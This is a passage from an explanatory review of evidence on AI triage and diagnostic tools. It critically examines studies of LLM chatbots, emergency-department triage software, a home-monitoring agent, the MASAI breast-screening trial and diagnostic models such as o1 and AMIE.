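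Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much the format matters. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the plainest variant of each of the 60 vignettes, both in its original wording and in a rewrite that presented the same facts in a patient's own style. A physician checked the rewrites. The models answered each wording in two ways, with a letter and in prose, which made four formats in total. Two LLMs then assigned each prose answer to an urgency level.

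| Wording | Answer | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original | Prose | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's style | Prose | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's style | Letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but under-triage on the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes tripled when the models answered a patient-style message in prose instead of the original prompt. It fell back to about a fifth when they had to answer the same message with a single letter.

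The prose answers explain much of this. For ketoacidosis without measurements, a typical answer identified the likely condition and told the patient to check her glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she couldn't take them. The four-level scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", so this advice doesn't fit it. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often chose the lower level. Every prose answer that counted as under-triage recommended same-day care.

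Scores for prose answers also depend on the judge's opinion. When the models answered the original wording in prose, the two judges read the same 24 responses to the emergency vignettes. One judged 11 of them under-triaged and the other 6, so the under-triage rate would be 46% or 25% depending on the judge.

Forcing a model to answer with a letter can also make it look less safe. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues asked five models about an asthma case of their own, 25 times per model in each format. When answering in prose, all five recommended emergency care every time. When forced to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 did so 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never, while the two Claude models still did so every time. The effect of format depends on the model and the case, so no standard correction can turn a vignette result into a rate for real conversations.

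### What the replication leaves open

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models instead of ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in Australia. These models ran without the instructions and safety features that OpenAI builds into ChatGPT Health. The replication also used only one of the 16 variants. On that variant, ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency vignettes in the original data, so the replication's 17% is fairly compared with 25%, a rate based on only four answers.

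The design also can't fully separate differences in scoring from differences in the advice itself. The models wrote a new answer in each format, and a model may decide differently when it has to pick a letter than when it can explain its answer. Some of the gap between 21% and 50% could be a real difference in the advice a patient would get.

Format doesn't fully explain ChatGPT Health's results either. Given the original prompt and the asthma case with measurements, all six models in the replication chose the emergency department in 12 out of 12 runs. Under the same rules, ChatGPT Health chose a lower level in 13 of 16 variants. According to the study log, its underlying model was GPT-5 mini, which was not among the six. The comparison suggests a weakness in the product as of January 2026, but it covers only one vignette.

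The correct answer for the asthma scenario is open to dispute, because the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the patient clearly needed the emergency department. That is one doctor's view against three, but those three co-wrote the original study. Asthma accounts for 28 of its 33 misses, so accepting "within 24 to 48 hours" for that scenario would leave 5, all in ketoacidosis.

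The most useful missing experiment would test models in a conversation. In the replication, 60% of all prose answers made the advice depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A test that stops after the first response treats it as the model's final decision. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that every model's questions would get the same answers.

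### Why a good model can do badly with its user

The advice could also be less accurate in a real conversation. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave adults common medical scenarios and asked them to decide what care to seek. Participants were randomly assigned to use either an LLM or whatever they would normally turn to. Ranji reports in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, that the LLMs gave accurate diagnoses and triage advice when they received the scenarios directly, but accuracy dropped sharply when a person had to describe them.

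Riddle (2026) reported for NPR, in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, that participants who consulted a chatbot identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next. These figures describe a person and a chatbot working together. Judging whether the chatbot helped requires comparing them with results for people who didn't use one. OpenAI told NPR that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since addressed some of the problems.

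Information can get lost at several points:

- The user may leave out the decisive symptom, because she doesn't know that it matters.
- The model may fasten on one word, or give different advice for two similar descriptions.
- The user may misread good advice or choose the wrong item from a list of possible causes.

Riddle gives an example of the first two. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", and the chatbot told that person to go to the emergency room. The other described the headache less dramatically, and the chatbot advised taking aspirin and staying at home. A doctor would have asked how the headache started and how bad it was, but the chatbot relied on the patient to volunteer these details.

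These losses can add up even if none of them is large. Suppose a model gives the right advice 95% of the time when it has the key facts and 40% of the time when it doesn't. If 60% of users supply those facts, the advice is right in 73% of conversations. If one in five users who get the right advice misreads or ignores it, only 58% of all users receive the right advice and act on it. A vignette study that gives the model all the key facts would report 95% accuracy.

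This supports the claim by Ramaswamy and colleagues that complete vignettes make a model look better than it is, at least when the model doesn't ask for missing information. In the interviews with simulated patients, even models that asked questions often obtained only about three-fifths of the facts. But Bean and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their study can't show how much higher or lower its 52% figure should be.

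Doctors disagree about what patients should do in the meantime. Ranji advises against using public LLMs for diagnosis or triage. Robert Wachter, a physician at the same university, told NPR that he encourages patients to use these tools because the advice is "substantially better than nothing". The two are partly answering different questions, because a patient who can phone a nurse has a better option than a chatbot, while one who can't afford or reach any care may not.

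### Psychiatric emergencies

Other chatbots overstate urgency more often than they understate it. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 112 invented psychiatric cases, spread evenly over four levels of urgency. The models rated urgency too high 763 times and too low 23 times.

The raw counts exaggerate the contrast between over-triage and under-triage, because three-quarters of the cases were not emergencies and all the under-triaged cases were. The models over-triaged about 61% of the non-emergencies and under-triaged 5.5% of the emergencies (23 of 415; 95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that the models missed 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinician raters considered emergencies.

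The models assigned all 23 missed emergencies to the level for assessment within 24 to 48 hours. They often wrote in their explanations that the person was deteriorating or could no longer protect themselves, but chose the lower level because there was no active suicidal intent, current violence or other classic sign of an emergency. ChatGPT Health reasoned similarly in the asthma case, giving more weight to the absence of an obvious danger sign than to the overall picture. The models rated their confidence as high in every miss, so their stated confidence gave no warning of the errors.

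The models did worst on cases that needed an assessment within a week. They classified 19.6% of these correctly, less than the 25% expected from random guessing, and rated the rest as too urgent. Clinicians also agreed with one another less often at the middle urgency levels, so part of the error may come from the reference standard.

The models ranked the cases in a similar order and differed mainly in their thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies also tended to over-triage more. Weilnhammer and colleagues worked out a rule for each model that moved some of its answers to a different urgency level. The rules improved accuracy on new messages about the same cases without increasing the number of missed emergencies. It is unknown whether they would work for unfamiliar cases.

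The answer format mattered much less here than in the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes. When the models gave a one-sentence recommendation instead of a label, they missed 3.8% of emergencies. One likely reason is that the prompt asked for the timing of any assessment in that sentence, which left little room for the conditional plans that had troubled the judges in the replication. A prose test can therefore give similar results to a multiple-choice test if it requires the model to state when the patient should be assessed.

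These results come from favourable conditions. Each message contained every fact needed for the decision, and the median length was 564 words, whereas a person in crisis may write two lines. LLMs wrote the cases and messages, although a psychiatrist screened the cases. Three of the researchers are Microsoft employees or contractors, and Microsoft, which makes a competing health chatbot, paid for the clinician ratings.

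Weilnhammer and colleagues also cite *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenEvidence on the same 60 vignettes as ChatGPT Health. OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors that retrieves medical literature, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies, but none of those that included measurements. So two products can get very different scores on the same benchmark, and a failure in one is weak evidence about chatbots in general.

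### Tools tested on real patients

The four real-world studies reviewed by Alamoudi and colleagues did not use invented cases, but none tested an LLM. Their under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and each study measured something different.

| Tool | Cases behind the rate | Compared with | What counted as under-triage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web symptom checker, Finland | 877 | Nurse's assessment | Any lower urgency than the nurse chose | 17.2% |
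| Waiting-room tablet, Canada | 581 | Physician's triage | A missed urgent case with potential for harm | 2% |
| Smartphone app, Netherlands | 126 | Telephone nurse | Advice not to call when the nurse advised contact | 11% |
| COVID-19 self-triage, United States | 16 | Emergency visit within 48 hours | No emergency advice for a patient who then went | 12.5% |

The Finnish and Canadian rates differ mostly because the studies defined under-triage differently. In Finland, the tool assigned a lower urgency than the nurse did for 151 patients, which the study reported as under-triage of 17.2%. The researchers judged 130 of these differences to be safe. The other 21 were cases that the nurse considered urgent and the tool did not rate as urgent. Counting only those 21 gives a rate of 2.4%, close to the Canadian 2%, and leaves the 97.6% that the study reported as "safe triage". When the Finnish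 researchers reviewed the 21 cases individually, they found none in which the patient's safety had suffered.

The American study used patients' behaviour as its reference standard, which distorts the results in its own way. More than half the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not go to an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to go, and others may have ignored good advice.

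Over-triage ranged from 8% in the Netherlands to 29% in Finland, and was 27% among the emergency patients in Canada. In the Dutch study, 60% of the people the app over-triaged intended to follow its advice, so many of these errors could lead to unnecessary calls and appointments.

Alamoudi and colleagues pooled the three studies that compared the tools with clinicians and estimated under-triage at 5.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 92%. When they applied a single definition, whether the patient needed professional contact or could manage at home, the estimate was 5.9% and the interval narrowed to 0.8% to 32.6%. That interval is still wide enough to include both a very safe tool and one that wrongly leaves a third of all its users at home.

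The evidence is also more limited than the numbers of participants suggest. The Dutch study had 4,456 respondents, but only 126 cases could be compared with a nurse's advice. The Canadian tool caught all the emergencies among its primary care patients, but there were only ten. None of the four studies compared accuracy between groups of patients or systematically recorded whether anyone was harmed after following the advice.

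## Do triage tools used by hospital and clinic staff make fewer errors?

Some weak evidence suggests that they do. In a large study of one tool in daily use, nurses recognised slightly more of the patients who needed critical care, but the study had no control group. Other studies tested software on past records or have flaws that make their results hard to interpret.

### TriageGO in three emergency departments

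In a 2025 NEJM AI paper, Taylor and colleagues studied TriageGO, the commercial tool that recommends an acuity level to the nurse, in three emergency departments in one US health system. They compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. The table combines their main results with figures Levin and colleagues later published from the same project.

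| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing critical care whom triage recognised | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Visits at levels 1 and 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Time from arrival to a care area | 12 min | 8 min |
| Median length of stay | 311 min | 292 min |

(The shares for levels 1 and 2 are a calculation from the other levels.)

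Before the tool was introduced, triage missed 212 of every 1,000 patients who needed critical care. Afterwards it missed 169, about a fifth fewer. Triage was no better or worse at recognising patients who needed emergency surgery, although the risk of needing it is one of the two that can lead the tool to recommend level 1 or 2.

Visits at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, from 22,769 before to 22,721 after, even though total visits rose. So nurses don't seem to have caught more critically ill patients just by escalating more people. If the improvement was real, they became better at choosing whom to escalate.

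The largest change was in the share of visits at levels 4 and 5, the least urgent, which rose by about half. Many of these patients can go to a fast-track area, which may help explain the shorter stays. But a critically ill patient whom a nurse wrongly sends to fast track may be worse off than one who waits at level 3, and the overall rate of 83.1% doesn't distinguish between these two errors.

Because nurses could overrule the tool, the results describe nurses and software working together and don't show how accurate the software would be alone.

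### What a before-and-after comparison cannot exclude

A before-and-after study compares the same departments at two different times, so anything else that changed between those times could have caused the difference.

The season is one possible explanation. The rollout ran from 19 May 2021 to 4 April 2023. For a department that started on either date, the "before" period fell mostly in autumn and winter and the "after" period mostly in spring and summer. Flu and pneumonia are more common in winter, which could affect both the share of minor cases and how easily nurses spot critically ill patients.

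The pandemic may also have affected the results. The 180 days before May 2021 began in November 2020, when many people with minor complaints were avoiding hospitals. Visits rose by 9.6% after the tool's introduction, and Levin and colleagues attribute the increase to the capacity that shorter stays created. But some of those patients may have been returning after the pandemic, which would also have raised the share of visits at levels 4 and 5.

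Introducing a tool also draws attention to triage. Nurses who have just had training may assess patients more carefully for a few months, even if the software's advice is not useful. 180 days is too short to tell whether an improvement lasts.

Statistical adjustment can remove some of these influences, but only those that someone has measured. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and after adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed 15.6 of those minutes to the tool.

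The way the study scored triage may also favour the tool. The researchers judged triage by critical care, one of the outcomes TriageGO predicts, so nurses who follow the tool should match that standard more closely. This scoring gives no credit for overriding the tool to help a patient in severe pain.

A stronger design was possible because the three departments started at different times. Researchers could have randomized the starting order and compared each department with those still waiting to start, so that the season and the pandemic affected both groups. With only three departments, chance differences between them would still have affected the results. Ashour and colleagues judged another multisite study of AI triage to be at serious risk of bias, mainly because it also compared two periods without a control group.

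The maker's involvement is another reason to want independent confirmation. The maker funded the TriageGO study, and the later economic analysis lists affiliations with Danaher or Radiometer for four of its eight authors. Danaher owns both Radiometer and Beckman Coulter, which sells the tool.

That economic analysis also shows why a hospital might buy the tool even if it doesn't reduce errors. Revenue in the three departments rose by $15.4 million. If most of a department's costs are fixed, as the researchers assumed when taking a hospital manager's perspective, operating margin rose by $12.6 million. If every additional visit costs as much as the average one, it rose by only $0.9 million.

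### Can Infermedica's odds ratio be an effect of the tool?

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), a study at a state hospital in Istanbul, reported much larger benefits. It compared the commercial tool Infermedica with the ESI and the Manchester Triage System, a five-level scale used in Europe. Each system covered 6,000 adults who came to the emergency department over 23 days in October and November 2024. With Infermedica, the nurse entered the patient's age, sex, one to three symptoms, medical history and any available vital signs, and the software recommended an urgency category.

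| | Infermedica | ESI | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15.0 min | 25.1 min | 34.9 min |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |
| Triage errors | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Patients rated "poor risk" | 9.9% | 10.2% | 20.0% |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system (odds ratio 0.39, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47) and 39% lower than with the ESI (odds ratio 0.61). There are several reasons not to attribute either difference to the tool.

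The groups do not look comparable. Boğa defined "poor risk" in the same way for all three systems, using vital signs, symptoms and preliminary diagnoses. If the allocation was random, each group should have had about the same share of poor-risk patients, but the share was twice as high in the Manchester group. That is a difference of about 600 patients, which chance cannot explain. Either the Manchester group was sicker from the start, or the risk rating depended on the triage system. This imbalance doesn't explain the difference between Infermedica and the ESI, because those two groups had almost the same share of poor-risk patients.

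The statistical model also adjusted for triage category, which a triage tool itself determines, so the adjusted ratio could be wrong in either direction. If Infermedica saved lives by moving the right patients into a more urgent category, comparing only patients in the same category would hide part of that benefit. If it put patients who were less ill in the urgent category, its urgent patients would seem to do better even if the tool helped nobody.

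It is also unclear what determined which triage system nurses used for each patient. Boğa describes the study as observational but also describes a computer-generated random allocation. The ethics committee approved the study in June 2025, seven months after the last patient's visit, and waived consent because the research used routine, anonymised data. If the researchers selected patients from the records afterwards, the choice of system may not have been random.

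The reported confidence interval is so narrow that it would also require a surprisingly large number of deaths. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.098 for the logarithm of the odds ratio. The square of that standard error is roughly one divided by the number of deaths in one group plus one divided by the number in the other. With an odds ratio of 0.39, that implies about 150 deaths with Infermedica and 370 with the Manchester system, or one death for every 23 patients. Yet the study excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate life-saving treatment, and counted only deaths during the emergency visit.

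The reported error rates also don't match the number of charts reviewed. Two emergency physicians reviewed 300 charts from each group, but the results table lists 57, 130 and 162 errors out of 6,000 patients. No whole number of errors in 300 charts gives a rate of 0.93% or 2.17%. The nearest counts would be about 3, 7 and 8, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

The satisfaction scores also look odd. All the Infermedica patients' scores fell between 8 and 10 and all the Manchester patients' scores fell between 6 and 8, which would be surprising in a survey with 12,800 responses.

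Boğa reports no ties to the companies involved. He warns that the study cannot show cause and effect, and suggests that staff enthusiasm for a new system may have influenced the results. The shorter waits may justify a proper trial, but the mortality figure should not be used to estimate how many lives such a tool would save.

### What the reviews add

The pooled AUC of 0.874 in the October 2026 meta-analysis by Ashour and colleagues comes from only four studies, published between 2018 and 2021. In the same studies, conventional triage had AUCs between 0.740 and 0.797, and the models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

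Part of that advantage arises because a model gives each patient a separate risk score, while a triage scale puts many patients at the same level. AUC counts two patients at the same level as a tie, worth half a correct ranking. When almost half of all visits are at level 3, as in the TriageGO departments before they adopted the tool, a scale gets only half credit for many comparisons, even if every nurse applies it perfectly. Finer ranking helps staff decide whom to see next, but a scale's coarser ranking doesn't mean that the nurses made errors.

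The results also varied widely between studies. Ashour and colleagues estimated that a model in a new setting could have an AUC from 0.803 to 0.922. They judged only one of the 14 prediction-model studies they reviewed to be at low risk of bias. Poor reporting of calibration was a common weakness.

The researchers modelled, rather than observed, the projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits and the extra false alarms. Where a study didn't report how common critical illness was, they typically assumed a rate of 5% to 10%. On the same assumption, the improvement in the TriageGO study would mean about 22 to 43 fewer misses per 10,000 visits. The two estimates are similar, but this is limited reassurance because one comes from a study without a control group and both depend on the assumed rate.

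An earlier review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), found even less evidence. It identified six studies, none of them randomised. One, from China, reported that machine learning reduced mis-triage from 1.2% to 0.9% of patients, or three fewer errors per 1,000. The review's abstract gives a range of 0.3% to 8.9% for such reductions, but the upper figure appears to be a mistake, because the review's own table lists 8.9% as the under-triage rate of a symptom app for patients.

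The Chinese baseline of 1.2% is also far below the 14.5% to 33% reported for ordinary emergency triage. A narrower definition of error is a more likely explanation than unusually accurate staff.

Randomised trials could settle much of this, but neither review found one that tested an AI tool for triage staff. Ashour and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of 2025, and the only randomised trial they included tested remote triage. Boğa published a comparison in 2026 and describes its allocation as random, but the study's problems are too serious for it to provide the missing evidence.

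Some studies test whether software triages better than people, rather than whether it helps them. According to the European Society for Emergency Medicine's press release *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients*, clinicians outperformed AI in research from Vilnius University. Renata Jukneviciene, who presented the study, said that AI could be useful alongside clinical staff but should not triage patients alone. Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether software helps a nurse, because she may ignore a tool that is more accurate than she is or benefit from a less accurate one that detects things she misses.

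### An agent that triages readings from patients' homes

Clinics also triage patients who are not in the building. People with heart failure or lung disease may measure their blood pressure, oxygen level or weight at home, and staff must decide which readings need a response. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent called Sentinel on this task. The agent is an LLM, Claude Opus 4.6, that chooses which parts of a patient's record to look up before it assigns one of four levels:

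- emergency, for contact within an hour
- urgent, for contact within 24 hours
- monitor, for review within 14 days
- not an issue

The researchers used 500 past readings from 340 patients, so the agent's decisions affected nobody's care. Three of six clinicians rated each reading, and the majority view served as the reference standard. All three chose different levels for 33 readings, which left 467 for the main analysis. The agent matched the majority on 69.4% of these, over-triaged 105 (22.5%) and under-triaged 38 (8.1%).

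The under-triage rate across all readings is misleadingly low, because more than half were "not an issue" and could not be under-triaged. Among the 225 that could, the rate was 16.9%. The agent caught 23 of the 24 emergencies. But of the 104 readings that the majority considered urgent or an emergency, it put 12 in the two lower levels, which mean a review within 14 days or no action.

Kim and colleagues emphasise a comparison between the agent and individual clinicians. They checked each clinician's rating against the other two reviewers' when those two agreed, and checked the agent's ratings the same way. The agent identified 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians 24. These 40 comparisons come from only 24 readings, and one nurse practitioner accounted for 7 of the clinicians' 16 misses. The clinicians also worked quickly, with median times of 7 to 28 seconds per reading. The agent rated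 56 readings as emergencies, while the majority of reviewers rated 24 that way, so the agent's high sensitivity partly reflects a lower threshold.

A simple rule with fixed cut-offs missed fewer cases than the agent did. In the table, a reading counts as needing action if the majority rated it urgent or an emergency.

| | Missed readings that needed action | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 12 of 104 | 52 of 363 |
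| Fixed cut-offs | 2 of 104 | 148 of 363 |

The agent raised 96 fewer false alarms than the rule but missed ten more cases, so it is better only if a miss is less than 9.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the agent's errors add up to 652 units of harm and the rule's to 248, where one false alarm is one unit.

That calculation assumes that staff respond properly to every alert. Kim and colleagues argue that they don't, and that excessive alerts contributed to the failure of earlier home-monitoring trials. The rule also put all 24 emergencies in the urgent category, so staff would not have known which patients to call within the hour.

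### How the agent's worst disagreements were re-judged

The researchers then checked whether the agent or the majority had been right in the 17 cases where the agent had chosen a level at least two steps higher. Two physicians rated these cases again separately, then agreed that none was a true case of over-triage.

That result depends on an unusual definition of over-triage. In 11 of the 17 cases, the physicians chose the agent's level or a higher one. In the other six, they chose a level between the majority's and the agent's, which the researchers labelled "debatable" and counted in the agent's favour. By the ordinary definition, the agent over-triaged those six patients (35%).

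The physicians could also see the agent's full reasoning and the original ratings. A detailed argument for escalation may have helped them notice something the first reviewers had missed, but it may also have persuaded them even when it was weak. Hiding the agent's answer from some of the physicians would have helped separate these effects. In one example that supports the agent, an 87-year-old woman had gained about five kilograms in two days, shortly after leaving hospital. Most of the first reviewers had rated her weight reading "not an issue", but one physician judged it urgent and the other an emergency.

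No physician re-judged the other 88 over-triage cases. Two LLMs sorted all 105 by clinical pattern, such as a large swing in blood pressure, but this sorting didn't determine who was right. One of the LLMs was the model that powered the agent.

The 38 under-triage cases had no second review. Re-examining only the cases where the agent seemed too cautious can improve its results but can't worsen them. A second review of the under-triage cases might have shown that the agent was right in some of them, but it might also have shown that some were more dangerous than the majority had thought.

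This check matters more for under-triage than for over-triage. Whoever calls the patient about a false alarm discovers the mistake, but if the agent marks a dangerous reading as "not an issue", nobody may look at it again until the patient gets worse. A thorough check would also include a random sample of readings that the agent and the majority both rated low, since both could have missed the same problem.

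The reference standard was uncertain. All three reviewers agreed on only 42.8% of the readings, and pairs of reviewers agreed on an average of 59.7%. If one reviewer's concern is enough to classify a reading as urgent, the agent's sensitivity for readings that need action falls from 88.5% to 80.0%. AnsibleHealth developed the agent and funded the study, whose authors include the six clinicians who rated the readings.

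### What each study counted as an error

| Study | Reference standard | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | Whether the patient needed critical care | Failing to recognise a patient who did | 21.2% of such patients before, 16.9% after |
| Boğa | Two physicians reviewing charts | A wrong category that led to delayed or inappropriate treatment | 0.93% with Infermedica |
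| Ashour and colleagues | Critical care or deterioration | None, because AUC measures ranking | AUC of 0.874 |
| Kim and colleagues | Majority of three clinicians | Any difference in level | 22.5% too high, 8.1% too low |

Infermedica's error rate (0.93%) looks about 18 times lower than the rate of missed critical illness with TriageGO (16.9%), but most of that gap could come from the different denominators. Boğa calculated Infermedica's rate over all patients, whereas Taylor and colleagues included only patients who needed critical care. If 5% of visits involve such a patient, missing 16.9% of them amounts to 0.8% of all visits, slightly less than Infermedica's rate.

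The same triage decision can also count as an error under one definition but not another. Suppose a nurse gives the woman with the ache across her chest level 3, and two hours later a doctor finds a small heart attack and admits her to an ordinary ward. She would not count as a missed critical case in the TriageGO study, because she neither died nor went to intensive care. Boğa's reviewers would probably record an error, because the low priority delayed her treatment. Under Kim and colleagues' method, the decision would be an error if at least two of three clinicians thought she should have been seen sooner.

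## How reliable is AI that reads scans or proposes a first diagnosis?

AI often finds the right answer on a scan or in a patient's record, in some studies more often than doctors do. There is less evidence that it helps doctors make better decisions. None of the studies below shows that patients live longer or recover more often because of it.

Research on these tools can support three separate claims:

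- The right diagnosis is on the list, meaning that the software named it or marked the right scan.
- The clinician decides better with the software than without it.
- The patient fares better as a result.

Evidence that software diagnoses accurately doesn't show that it improves care, because it can name the right disease on a list that nobody reads. Counting the mistakes that doctors correct doesn't show how much harm they prevent either, since some of those mistakes might never have harmed the patient.

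### Two ways to sort scans

Some software flags urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner, and a miss costs the patient time.

Other software decides how many radiologists read a scan. Where two would normally read each one, the software can assign a single reader to scans that look low-risk. If it mistakenly rates a scan with a tumour as low-risk, only one radiologist will read that scan. If that radiologist also misses the tumour, nobody else will look for it until the patient has symptoms or returns for her next screening.

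In the Hamburg simulation, flagging shortened the average wait for a report but lengthened the longest wait. In a real hospital, the time saved also depends on whether the radiologist notices the flag and can reach someone who can treat the patient. A faster report of a brain haemorrhage helps only if treatment also starts sooner, so a study that measures only the time to the report can't show that patients fared better.

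### The MASAI breast screening trial

The best evidence on using AI to decide how many radiologists read each scan comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard breast screening. In standard screening, two breast radiologists read each mammogram, according to Lund University. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two read it.

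The final results, published in January 2026, concern interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as breast cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The table combines figures from HealthDay (2026), epocrates and ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

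| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 29% more | baseline |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | about 80% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% less | baseline |

(The sensitivity of AI-supported screening is a calculation from the other figures. The detection and workload figures come from earlier analyses of the trial.)

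These results support the claim that clinicians make better decisions with AI. Radiologists working with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Specificity was 98.5%, so about 790 women in each group had a false alarm.

The researchers used a non-inferiority design, testing whether AI-supported screening was worse than standard screening by more than a margin set in advance, and found that it was not. ecancer went further and reported that AI reduced later breast cancer diagnoses by 12%. That figure is the relative difference between the two groups' rates of interval cancer, which affected about 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. A rough calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference.

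The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Based on the figures, standard screening found about 262 cancers and AI-supported screening about 338, or 76 more, yet there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Standard screening might have found many of the others at the next round, so AI would have let those women start treatment earlier. Some might never have caused symptoms, and finding those would have exposed women to unnecessary treatment. Both kinds of cancer raise measured sensitivity. ecancer also reported fewer aggressive and advanced cancers in the two years after AI-supported screening, which would be a benefit, but the results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

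If every mammogram had either one reading or two, the 44% cut in workload implies that about 88% had only one. epocrates concludes that single reading with AI may be a viable alternative to double reading, but this simplifies what the trial tested. Mammograms with high risk scores still went to two radiologists, and the marks on the images may have helped radiologists find some of the additional cancers. A screening programme that adopted only one part of the system might not get the same results.

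### A diagnosis from the emergency record

Software that reads a mammogram works from the same image as the radiologist, whereas a model that diagnoses from text depends on what someone chose to write down.

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, Science, 2026) tested OpenAI's model o1 on the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two experienced internal medicine doctors read the same text, with the information available at triage, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. At each stage, they each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors scored the lists without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a list contained the exact diagnosis or something very close.

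| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 had the right diagnosis on its list for 51 of the 76 patients and missed it for 25, while the two doctors had it for 42 and 38. The gap narrowed as more information arrived, and the differences were statistically significant only at the two earlier stages.

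The blinding seems to have worked, because one scorer answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94% when asked whether a list came from a person or an AI. But the two initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists, so the percentages based on those scores depend on how they settled their disagreements.

This is good evidence that the right diagnosis is often on the list. How far it applies to triage depends partly on which patients were included. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reports that the researchers selected only patients whom the hospital went on to admit. The sample therefore leaves out everyone the doctors sent home, and a missed heart attack is especially dangerous in that group.

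The triage record also contained a presumptive diagnosis and the nurse's note and acuity level, so o1 drew on the nurse's judgement and did not replace it. The two doctors had the same text, but they specialised in internal medicine, and emergency doctors might have done better or worse.

A list of diagnoses also doesn't determine which patient should be seen first. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions are often about triage, immediate treatment and where to send the patient next, more than the exact diagnosis. For these decisions, the most important thing is that the list includes the dangerous possibilities. In a separate experiment with 18 teaching cases, the researchers measured what share of the diagnoses a doctor "cannot miss" appeared in lists based on the triage information. An earlier version of the model, o1-preview, included a median of 92%, which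 was not significantly more than GPT-4 or the doctors.

### What the text leaves out

A written record contains only part of what a nurse or doctor notices. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues point out that clinicians also use what they hear, such as distress in a patient's voice, and what they see, including medical images. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London adds that electrocardiograms are missing too. The record of the woman with an ache across her chest might give her pulse and blood pressure but not mention that she is grey and sweating.

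Restricting everyone to text makes the comparison fair, but it removes the doctors' usual advantage of having the patient in front of them. Their 50% and 55% are therefore poor estimates of how often they would identify the diagnosis in person.

The model is also out of date, as OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and has since replaced it several times. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues expect newer models to do at least as well, but their study can't show how much better they would be, if at all, or whether they would still miss the same kinds of patient. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that nobody had analysed where or for whom o1 failed, for example whether it made more errors with older patients or those who spoke little English.

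### AMIE in a primary care clinic

Unlike o1 in the emergency study, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) interviews the patient and then suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it between April and November 2025 with patients who had booked urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston.

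Each patient had a text chat with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE asked about the symptoms, summarised the answers and let the patient correct any mistakes. It then presented possible diagnoses as topics to raise with the doctor. The doctor or nurse practitioner received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

A doctor watched every chat live through a shared screen and had instructions to stop it in any of four situations:

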